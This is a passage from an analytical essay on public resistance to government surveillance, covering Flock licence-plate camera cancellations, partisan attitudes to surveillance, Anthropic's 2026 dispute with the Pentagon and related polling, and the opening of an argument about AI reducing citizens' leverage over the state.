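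Police can also search a shared national database of images from other places. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley, in a letter to the company, counted more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, scanning over 20 billion vehicles a month. Although one photograph of a car on a public road reveals little, a month of them can show where its driver works, worships and spends the night.

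### What turned people against them

Opposition to Flock's license plate readers grew as President Trump's immigration crackdown escalated. According to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), residents feared that local records would help federal agents find people to deport. Flock replied that it had no contracts with the federal agencies and that they could not directly access its data.

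Some cities then found that they did not control who searched their records. Mountain View, California, had designed its programme to keep out immigration enforcement and police from other states. An audit showed that federal agencies had gained access anyway, and the council voted unanimously in February 2026 to end the contract, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*. Flock told Santa Cruz, also in California, that its system had unintentionally let out-of-state agencies search the city's data, in breach of state law.

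In August 2026 a Washington Post investigation found more than 50 officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, some of them to track former partners. Official uses also caused alarm. Texas deputies used Flock data while investigating a woman they suspected of travelling for an abortion, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Law professor Catherine Crump, quoted in TechSpot (2026), cited reports that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. These uses gave liberals and conservatives different reasons to object.

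Some of the attention to Flock came from an advertisement it had nothing to do with. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Amazon's doorbell company Ring advertised a feature that searches neighbours' cameras for a lost dog, and many viewers found it creepy. Flock had a planned partnership with Ring, and *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the reaction spread to Flock's own network.

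### How residents acted

Flock cameras are easy to recognise once someone has pointed one out. Volunteers have mapped them on the website DeFlock, so residents can find the nearest one and ask the council about it. In Ayer, a small town in Massachusetts, the three-member board voted unanimously to cancel the town's Flock contract at a meeting where seven residents spoke. One said a camera faced her apartment building and recorded her whenever she left home, and that she was thinking of moving. Another pointed out that 214 communities had already cancelled (Withee 2026, *Ayer Select Board Votes to Cancel Flock Contract*).

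Campaigns in larger places needed more people. Nearly 200 attended a rally outside the city hall in Olympia, Washington, where campaigners answered the police department's claims point by point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the winning campaigns succeeded because they started with documented harms and avoided abstract arguments about privacy. That explanation fits the experiments in which a paragraph about a specific risk turned people against government AI. But EFF was describing its allies' victories, and campaigns that lost may have used the same approach.

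Two places voted on licence plate cameras on 3 November 2026. League City asked whether its police should keep using them, and the unofficial count was 25,436 (54 per cent) against and 21,673 in favour. The vote was advisory, but the council had unanimously promised to follow it and to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying the result. *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026) reported that the city was already moving to end the programme the day after the vote. In York, Maine, residents petitioned for a vote and passed a measure that removes the town's plate readers and requires voters to approve any new surveillance technology.

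Lipton (2026), in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, wrote that voters had "overwhelmingly" rejected the devices, but that overstates League City's margin of 8 percentage points. The result still counts against the acquiescence view, which predicts that people will accept surveillance if it seems to work. League City's mayor had told residents that the cameras "definitely work," citing the recovery of a missing 15-year-old. Tempe, Arizona, also switched off its cameras, although police had solved crimes with them and monthly audits had found no misuse.

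However, League City's voters could only keep the system or reject it. Some of the 54 per cent might have accepted cameras that outside agencies could not search. York held its vote because enough residents had signed a petition, so opposition to the cameras was probably stronger there than in a typical town.

### San Diego's second shutdown

San Diego has switched off two networks of street cameras. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group that opposed the cameras, recounts the history. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which its sustainability department promoted as a way to monitor traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 streetlights contained cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. After residents found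 out, a coalition of civil rights groups and technology experts got the system turned off by late summer 2020.

In 2023 the council approved cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights despite objections from many of the same activists, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) found that the police and Flock had both breached the city's surveillance law, and advised the council to stop using the plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report on them. Hundreds of people, most of them opponents, spoke at the council's December meeting, but the council voted five to three to keep the plate readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). A majority backed the contract again in mid-2026.

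That majority collapsed in the autumn. In October Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, withdrew his support because of the fear they caused among immigrants. On 12 November news broke that the police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Another supporter, Raul Campillo, then changed sides. The mayor, who in October had said that limiting the cameras meant "making life easier for criminals", announced he would not veto an end to the programme. Four days after the news broke, the council voted 7–0 to end it, with two members absent. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted report from the local broadcaster KPBS, describes these changes of mind.

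A year of loud opposition had not been enough to win. The misuse story probably had such an effect because campaigners had already made the council doubt the system, and because the council had a quick way to respond. San Diego's surveillance law requires a yearly review at which council members can cancel a technology. The review normally takes place in December, but the council president brought it forward. Like the sunset clause in Section 702, the review spared opponents from having to persuade anyone to reopen the question.

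### Councils that kept the cameras

The effect of misuse varied from place to place. *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns* (Frank, 2026) reports that the city council renewed its contract for the cameras by five votes to three in August 2026, after police had disclosed two cases of misuse by officers. *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Smothers, 2026) describes widespread opposition from residents and says the council imposed new oversight on the company for the first time.

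Other councils renewed their Flock camera contracts. Carrollton, Texas, kept 82 cameras despite residents' concerns about surveillance, secrecy and cost (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*). Cleveland's council approved its renewal in July (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Warily Approves Flock Safety Renewal*). In Missouri, Jefferson City's council kept its 21 cameras with one dissenting vote (Kaminski, 2026, *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*). Three months later, the council in Columbia, about 30 miles away, voted 5–2 not to renew after dozens of residents urged it to drop Flock (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

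Opposition often changed the terms of contracts it could not end. Dunwoody, Georgia, twice delayed renewing its contract with Flock and negotiated extra safeguards. San Jose's council voted unanimously to keep its camera network but scale back parts of it, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Flock cut its default data retention period from 30 days to seven and began requiring officers to enter a case code before searching.

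How much these concessions matter depends on whether anyone enforces them. Mountain View also had strict rules, but they failed because the software did not apply them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found Flock's changes largely unsatisfying.

### Counting the cancellations

By March 2026, about 30 cities were known to have cancelled plate-reader contracts since the start of 2025. By the autumn the number was several times higher, but the totals depend on who is counting. The main compilers are DeFlock; Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in California that runs the *Flock Termination Tracker*; and the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers.

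| Compiler | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| DeFlock, as reported by NPR | Cities that switched off cameras, rejected deals or cancelled contracts | About 100 in August 2026 |
| Secure Justice | Flock agreements that local bodies have ended, suspended or not renewed since 2021 | 214 in late August 2026 |
| Institute for Justice | Contracts with any plate-reader supplier that local governments have cancelled or not renewed since the start of 2025, leaving out pauses and changes of supplier | 284 on 22 October 2026 |

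The date probably explains most of the gap between the two larger totals. Secure Justice counted 90 cancellations in August alone, so two more months at a similar rate would add many more. The definitions also matter, because a city that replaces Flock with a competitor has ended a Flock contract but does not belong on the Institute for Justice's list. DeFlock's definition is broad, so its low total suggests its volunteers had recorded fewer cases. All three counts probably contain small errors. The Institute for Justice, for example, lists the city of Newburgh, New York, twice.

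Flock says it is gaining far more customers than it is losing. A spokesperson said that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about 10 to 1 in 2026, and its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that new customers would be seven times the number that left. The company has not disclosed how many it added. Secure Justice counted 165 losses in almost eight months of 2026, so a ratio of 10 to 1 would mean roughly 1,650 new city partnerships, or about a third of the 5,000 or so communities that use Flock's products. That seems like a lot for a company facing opposition.

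The spokesperson may have left out contracts that cities ended early. Of the 30 cancellations the Institute for Justice lists for October, 21 were early terminations. Even so, Flock may well have grown during the backlash. The 284 local governments on the list equal less than 6 per cent of the number of communities Flock serves.

Not every cancellation resulted from local protest, either. The Institute for Justice gives a short reason for each, and many of them cite residents' concerns, but one Minnesota county called the cameras "easy money to cut". Some cities acted because of their state government. In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, moved to stop state agencies funding Flock cameras, and Florida ordered plate readers off the land beside state highways. EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) points out that Texas police can still buy cameras with other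 money and that Florida's order does not cover city streets.

Police often made the decision themselves. In October, police chiefs or sheriffs made 8 of the 30 cancellations. A month earlier, the police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, decided to let the city's contract expire, saying "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system".

One cancellation can also lead to others. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew because the system was "less useful" now that other local governments had dropped it. When a town leaves, its cameras leave the shared network, so the remaining police forces have less to search. A campaign in one town can therefore weaken the case for the cameras in a neighbouring town where nobody has protested.

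### Replacing one supplier with another

A city that leaves Flock can keep recording its residents' cars by switching to another company. Denver and Longmont, both in Colorado, signed contracts with competitors in 2026, and Denver chose Axon, best known for police body cameras. Axon's chief executive told investors that a significant number of agencies wanted to switch. Austin, Texas, ended its Flock contract after more than 30 community groups campaigned against it, but EFF noted that the city still used plate readers through Axon.

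Some officials objected to the company more than to the technology. The mayor of Fitchburg, Wisconsin, said her city was not against plate readers, and its council gave the police 120 days to find a supplier that offered more control over the data. The day after the San Diego council's vote in December 2025, two of its leaders wrote a memo asking the police to look at other suppliers (LaCava and Lee, 2025, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*).

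A new supplier could be an improvement if it keeps outsiders away from the data. But Denver's residents had worried about immigration enforcement, and Axon has several multimillion-dollar contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, which runs that enforcement. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told NPR that cities switching suppliers were "just replacing one color of camera for another". Other cities refused any substitute. Tempe said it would not look for a new supplier, and Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras when it dropped Flock's.

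Police departments increasingly combine plate readers with facial recognition, drones, gunshot detectors and crime prediction in a single control centre. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks these integrated systems threaten privacy far more than plate readers alone, yet they have drawn almost no large-scale protest. They are harder to campaign against because the tools are connected through software, which residents can't photograph.

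Specialists may still notice the combined effect of separate proposals. In March 2026, the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, warned that three proposals before the city council would join plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones on one Flock platform (Berkeley PAB, 2026). A resident who looked at only one of the proposals could easily have missed this.

### San Francisco's ban and the vote of 2024

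Voters can also reverse limits on surveillance. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. The city's board of supervisors passed the ordinance by eight votes to one, and it also required the board's approval for other surveillance technology.

In March 2024 about 54 per cent of the city's voters passed Proposition E, which loosened that control. It let the police install public cameras and use drones more freely, and try out new surveillance technology for a year before having to submit a policy for it to the supervisors. Mayor London Breed had put the measure on the ballot amid widespread anger about crime, and its supporters heavily outspent its opponents.

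The proposition also relaxed the rules on car chases and reduced police paperwork, so the result does not show how many voters wanted more surveillance. It also does not prove that the public had changed its mind, because elected supervisors passed the original ban without a popular vote. Still, about the same share of voters voted to extend police surveillance in liberal San Francisco as voted to reject it in suburban Texas. Fear of crime and the wording on the ballot may matter more than a city's general politics.

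Police had found ways around the ban, because a local ban does not stop a neighbouring force from using face recognition software. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times since 2019, without getting a match.

### Britain's digital identity plan

In September 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national scheme for digital IDs, which people would hold on their phones and, by the end of the parliament, need to prove their right to work. The scheme is a good test of whether a public can stop a national government from collecting and checking information about everyone, although it was not an AI system.

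People had liked the idea of digital ID cards in the abstract. In June 2025 the polling organisation More in Common found 53 per cent in favour and 19 per cent against, but just after the announcement it found 31 per cent in favour and 45 per cent against. Some of the change was probably a reaction to Starmer, who was unpopular. A petition on Parliament's website gathered more than 2.9 million signatures, and the Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and Reform UK all opposed a compulsory scheme.

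The government at first told the petitioners it would go ahead, but in January 2026 it dropped the requirement to have the new ID. Employers would still have to make digital checks by 2029, but workers could use other documents, such as a passport with a chip. The government kept its plan for an optional digital ID and promised to consult the public on the details.

This was a real retreat on compulsion, which people had objected to most. But an optional ID can become hard to avoid if employers and public services come to expect it. An earlier Labour government passed a law for national identity cards in 2006. Opponents got rid of the scheme only after Labour lost the 2010 election, when the new coalition cancelled the cards and destroyed the register.

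### What the successful campaigns had in common

Flock's opponents could see the cameras they were fighting. They could also find the people responsible, since a town council usually has only a few members, who live locally and hold public meetings. EFF argues that residents gain leverage when they treat buying surveillance technology as a political decision rather than a technical one. Cancelling was also cheap. Tempe's contract was worth $80,000, and its police could go back to working without the cameras. Australia's government, by contrast, was protecting large expected savings when it defended Robodebt.

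Support for dropping the cameras also came from both parties. Tempe, which leans Democratic, and the nearby town of Cave Creek, which leans Republican, dropped Flock within three hours of each other. Hawley opened an investigation into the company on the same day that Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, promised a law against it. In Maine, legislators from both parties launched a petition to ban the cameras (Davis, 2026, *Local efforts to ban Flock cameras gain steam*). PBS's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* found candidates of both parties campaigning on the issue. A councillor could therefore vote to cancel without breaking with either party.

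Oklahoma City and Carrollton also had visible cameras and contracts they could cancel, so these advantages make success possible but don't guarantee it. Britain's campaign had no local council to persuade and no visible device to oppose. But the plan would have affected every worker, and opponents could fight it before the government had built anything or come to depend on it.

Opponents of a secret national programme have almost none of these advantages. Someone whose messages American agencies collect under Section 702 doesn't receive a letter or pass a camera, and no town council can cancel the collection. The surveillance continued even when the law expired. Opponents depend on leaks, lawsuits and the expiry dates that legislators write into surveillance laws.

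Local refusals can still limit what a national agency does if it relies on local data. The Border Patrol has used AI to search plate-reader records for driving patterns it considers suspicious, according to an expert quoted by TechSpot. Residents of League City can't end that practice, but they have voted to stop supplying it with records from 55 cameras. This works only while the agency has no other source. Flock also sells to businesses and neighbourhood groups, whose cameras remain when a council cancels its own contract.

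## Whether party loyalty outweighs concern about state power

Opposition to Flock's cameras came from both parties, but larger powers usually belong to a president or prime minister whom roughly half the voters support. Those voters may sincerely want limits on power and still not punish their own side for ignoring those limits, because doing so would help a party they like less. Polls that only measure whether people value democratic rules can't detect this, because respondents don't have to choose between those rules and their party.

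### What an undemocratic position costs a candidate

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how much voters would give up for democratic rules. They showed about 1,700 Americans pairs of invented candidates and asked which they would vote for. The candidates' party, background and policies varied at random, as in the conjoint experiments on government algorithms. Some candidates also took a position that violated a democratic principle. For example, a candidate might say that a governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party, or prosecute journalists who accused him of misconduct. Voters who rejected such a candidate had to give up anything else they liked about that candidate.

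Only about 13 per cent of respondents were willing to reject an undemocratic candidate when that meant voting for the other party. In the most realistic contests, where candidates also held their parties' usual policies, a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 3.5 per cent of the vote. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly, and both punished the other party's candidates more than their own for the same conduct.

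Graham and Svolik treat the decision as a trade-off. In simplified form, a voter abandons an undemocratic candidate of their own party if

value placed on democratic rules > advantage of one's own candidate on everything else

Suppose a voter counts democratic rules as worth 10 points and prefers her party's candidate by 6 points on everything else. If that candidate promises to ignore the courts, she will vote for the opponent. If the parties then move apart until she prefers her own side by 15 points, she will vote for her party's candidate despite the same promise, although she values the courts as much as before. Polarisation weakens the public as a check in this way, and the results are consistent with this explanation. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were less likely to punish undemocratic candidates, and so were voters choosing between candidates with very different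 platforms. Voters who saw little difference in policy between the candidates punished undemocratic ones at about four times the rate of voters who strongly favoured one candidate.

A real election showed a similar pattern. In May 2017, Greg Gianforte was the Republican candidate for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives. He assaulted a reporter on the evening before election day. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare votes cast before and after the news. Most voters stayed with their party, and Gianforte won by about 6 points.

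Later research has supported parts of this account and complicated others. Svolik and three co-authors ran similar experiments in seven European countries (*In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right*, 2023) and found that supporters of the far right were especially willing to overlook undemocratic positions. But David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) reduced Americans' dislike of the other party in experiments without increasing their support for democratic norms. Friendlier feelings between the parties may therefore not help much if their policies remain as far apart.

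### Elections that removed governments

The best reply to Graham and Svolik is that a few defectors can be enough to decide a close election. If 3.5% of all voters switch to the opponent, a governor who was heading for a 52–48 win loses by 48.5 to 51.5. A governor heading for a 60–40 win would survive the same loss, so party loyalty protects a government most where its lead is already large.

An experiment also can't reproduce everything a real campaign does. Respondents read one line about a candidate's position, without months of warnings from opposition parties and newspapers, and no campaign tried to bring new people to the polls.

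Voters have sometimes removed governments that had weakened the checks on their own power. In 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. She called an election in 1977 and lost both her majority and her seat. In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing the courts under political control. Its share of the vote fell from about 44 per cent in 2019 to 35 per cent in 2023, when turnout reached a record 74 per cent. Three opposition groups, which together won about 54 per cent, then formed a government.

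Neither result shows that voters acted mainly to defend democratic rules. India's emergency included a forced sterilisation campaign, and Polish voters were also angry about inflation and a near-total ban on abortion. Most Law and Justice supporters stayed with the party, and it remained the largest single party. The defeats were not decisive either. Indians returned Gandhi to power in 1980, and Poland's new government struggled to undo the changes to the courts because presidents allied with Law and Justice could veto its laws.

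Still, an opposition can win without converting a ruling party's loyal supporters. It needs the votes of the party's least attached supporters and of people who don't usually vote, and it needs elections that the government can lose.

### Phone surveillance under Bush and Obama

American opinion polls show that party loyalty can shift concern about surveillance, one of the concerns that the resistance view relies on. In January 2006, under the Republican president George W. Bush, 51 per cent of Americans found an NSA surveillance programme acceptable. In June 2013, days after Snowden's first revelations and with the Democrat Barack Obama in office, 56 per cent found another NSA programme acceptable, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013). The totals were similar, but the party figures in Talking Points Memo's *56 Percent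 Of Americans Say Phone Tracking Is Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013) show that the parties had reversed positions.

| Percentage who found the programme acceptable | January 2006, under Bush | June 2013, under Obama |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | 75 | 52 |
| Democrats | 37 | 64 |

Pew's two questions described different programmes (Pew Research Center, 2013). In 2006 it asked about listening to terrorism suspects' calls and reading their e-mails without court approval. In 2013 it asked about secret court orders to track the calls of millions of Americans. The earlier programme was more intrusive but had a narrower target.

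The wording may have affected the two parties differently, for example if Democrats cared more about the court orders and Republicans more about the millions of ordinary people. But there would probably have been a shift even if the wording had been identical. Pew Research Center's *Balancing Act* (2013) reports that the share of Republicans concerned about the government collecting too much information on people like them rose from 39 per cent in 2007, under Bush, to 72 per cent in 2012, under Obama.

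People who changed their minds were not necessarily hypocrites. A Democrat could reasonably have trusted Obama more than Bush not to misuse phone records, in the same way that many Americans trusted a local sheriff with AI more than the FBI. But surveillance powers usually outlast the president who holds them, so a voter who accepts a phone database because of who runs it is also accepting it for that person's successors.

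Party loyalty may even affect whether people want secret programmes disclosed. In May 2006 a Gallup poll found that most Democrats supported news reporting on secret anti-terror programmes, while most Republicans thought the press should not reveal them. Pew Research Center (2013) found that opinion in both parties had changed by July 2013. A public check starts with disclosure, which people seem to welcome most when it embarrasses the other party.

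Under this pattern, some people always object, because the party out of power has reason to distrust the government, so the resistance view is partly right. But the objectors are mostly people whose votes the president has already lost. The legislators best placed to restrain a president usually belong to the president's party, and their voters have stopped worrying.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

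A 2026 dispute over state surveillance differed from earlier ones because a supplier objected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

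In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to accept broader use or lose the contract. The company refused. President Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.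 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The government's case is partly about who should decide. Hegseth held that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. The appeals court accepted a more practical argument. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the court found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract.

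Anthropic was concerned that its products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, but its legal argument is about the punishment, a Pentagon designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also says the secretary, Pete Hegseth, skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress had required. A government can refuse to buy a product whose conditions it dislikes, but the designation also restricts what other contractors may use.

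The two positions differ only over legal uses that Anthropic would refuse. There may be many such uses in surveillance, because American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine that data into a record of someone's life. If Congress banned this kind of mass surveillance, a promise to stick to lawful purposes would rule it out, and Anthropic's condition would matter much less.

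The dispute also tests refusal to cooperate, one way people can act on an objection. When a government depends on a company's software, the company has some ability to refuse. If the designation stands, other suppliers will know that they risk the same treatment if they refuse. A supplier's refusal is an awkward substitute for a public check in any case, since voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and can't remove them.

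### What Americans told pollsters about the dispute

Four polls asked Americans about these questions within three weeks. The polling firm Morning Consult conducted the earliest on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports the answers of 1,976 adults. Change Research, another polling firm, surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March for its *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). The table shows the percentage of respondents who took each position.

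| Position | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | ITIF | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the constitution | ITIF | 70 | 74 | 71 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, whatever the government wants | ITIF | 67 | 73 | 65 |
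| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance | ITIF | 53 | 58 | 43 |
| The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | ITIF | 45 | 57 | 29 |
| Anthropic is right in its dispute with Hegseth | Change Research | 47 | 78 | 14 |

Democrats and Republicans agreed almost completely on general principles, but the gap between them widened as the questions got closer to what the Trump administration was doing, from zero on lethal force to 28 percentage points on emergency laws and 64 on the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Most Republicans thought that warrantless AI monitoring was unconstitutional, and most sided with the official who had refused to promise that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance. They might not have seen a contradiction, since a person can oppose illegal surveillance and still think that a contractor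 should not police it. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer forbidding customers to eat with their right hand.

Some of the 64-point gap probably comes from the wording, because Change Research named Hegseth and described his position. But the two polls also sampled different groups, and in the time between the polls the government designated Anthropic a risk and the company sued, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of naming Hegseth. An experiment could measure that effect by naming Hegseth in the question for half the respondents and "the military" for the rest.

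In Change Research's poll, Republicans sided with Hegseth over Anthropic by 62 per cent to 14, while independents favoured Anthropic by 60 per cent to 17. The Republican result contradicts Change Research's claim that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines, though the degree varies".

The other two polls came from groups with a stake in the argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more safeguards on AI, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 76 per cent were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. A week before the survey, the group's president and vice-president of policy had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. Data for Progress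 carried out the Demand Progress poll, which also covered Section 702, over the same three days as the Morning Consult survey. In that poll, 66 per cent thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data.

A sponsor can get a helpful number without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, wording and headline, and by leaving an unwelcome poll unpublished. For example, the 76 per cent who were concerned about surveillance may include people who still accept it. When ITIF's poll made people choose, 54 per cent called AI mass surveillance too dangerous and 30 per cent called it necessary for safety. The 54 per cent is still a clear majority, but much smaller than 76 per cent. Both polls came from Morning Consult, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the pollster's methods.

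Small changes to the question shifted answers within single polls too. In the Data for Progress poll, 66 per cent opposed forced access for analysing citizens' personal data, and 53 per cent opposed it for military operations. In ITIF's poll, 67 per cent thought companies had a responsibility to set limits, but only 53 per cent would let them do so when the alternative was full access for the military. When Change Research included a compromise between the company and the military as a third option, 23 per cent chose it, 42 per cent said the company should decide, and 17 per cent said the military should be able to use the technology regardless.

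No version of the question produced a majority for giving the military whatever it wanted. That finding is more reliable than any single percentage because it held across differently worded questions from sponsors with different aims. But ITIF's poll also found that 56 per cent of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12 per cent had heard a lot. Asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 per cent the military and 14 per cent AI companies, while 25 per cent were not sure. Many of those who backed a company's right to refuse evidently had little faith in the company either.

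### Whether AI decided votes in November 2026

Despite the majorities in these polls, Congress appears to have passed no law imposing Anthropic's two limits by late November, and the dispute remained in the courts. The midterm elections on 3 November gave voters a chance to press for the limits.

AI was an issue in the campaign. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, calls it newly prominent. The briefing lists concerns about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but does not list government surveillance.

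Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters seem very inconsistent. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used the exit poll as its evidence.

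Both numbers can be right because they come from different questions. Someone who thinks prices and health care are crucial and AI is a major factor belongs to the 56 per cent, but will name prices when allowed only one answer. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the same exit poll were most concerned with economics. Neither number shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had never come up. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. That is the most plausible reading, though the evidence does not rule out a larger effect in close contests.

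A popular opinion changes an election only if it changes individual votes. If 66 of 100 voters oppose forcing AI companies to provide access for analysing personal data, but only 4 of those 66 care enough to vote on it and 3 of those 4 already support the party that agrees with them, the issue changes only one vote. Party loyalty makes this worse because, once the parties have taken sides, the people who care most are likely to already support the party that agrees with them.

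Votes on a single issue remove that obstacle. In November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. In the local votes on number-plate cameras, too, people could oppose the cameras without abandoning their party. But national surveillance almost never appears on a ballot by itself.

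Politicians may also respond to public opinion before it has harmed them politically. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mills quotes a Democratic adviser who read this as a sign of public resistance, although he had not seen the governors' internal polling. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's campaign money after the candidates it backed did badly. He thinks a strong AI law has become much more likely to pass in early 2027, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

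The law Hashim has in mind would set safety standards for the most powerful models and require companies to test them and get approval. It would restrain AI developers, but not necessarily a government using their products. Public anger about AI seems aimed mostly at companies, and a government can satisfy much of it without giving up any surveillance powers.

Oversight of the government could still increase as a by-product of the election, because voters who were mainly worried about prices will have given subpoena powers to people who want to investigate surveillance. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to examine how the Pentagon uses AI in military planning, what limits apply, and how its relationships with AI developers have influenced its decisions. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) lists federal power and civil liberties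 among four issues that will drive investigations. But these investigators will be examining a president of the other party, and people worry about state power more readily when their opponents hold it. In 2013, with their own president in office, 64 per cent of Democrats found the NSA's phone tracking acceptable.

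## Whether public resistance keeps its force when the state needs fewer people

Elections, lawsuits and council votes work only if the losers comply. A president could in principle ignore a lost vote in Congress. Presidents seldom try, partly because they would need officials to carry out unlawful orders, soldiers to face the crowds, and workers to keep the economy running. On the lost-leverage view, AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

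Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence a state explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because a state that needs capable workers and loyal soldiers has to look after them regardless of its constitution. They think the implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

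### Workers and taxpayers

Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later. As a warning, they cite rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of the army and rich families, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. The same might gradually happen in a democracy that got most of its revenue from AI companies.

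Automation would also weaken strikes. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, a share that has barely changed in a century. In a standard simplified model of production,

output lost in a strike = 1 − (share of workforce still working)^(labour's share of income)
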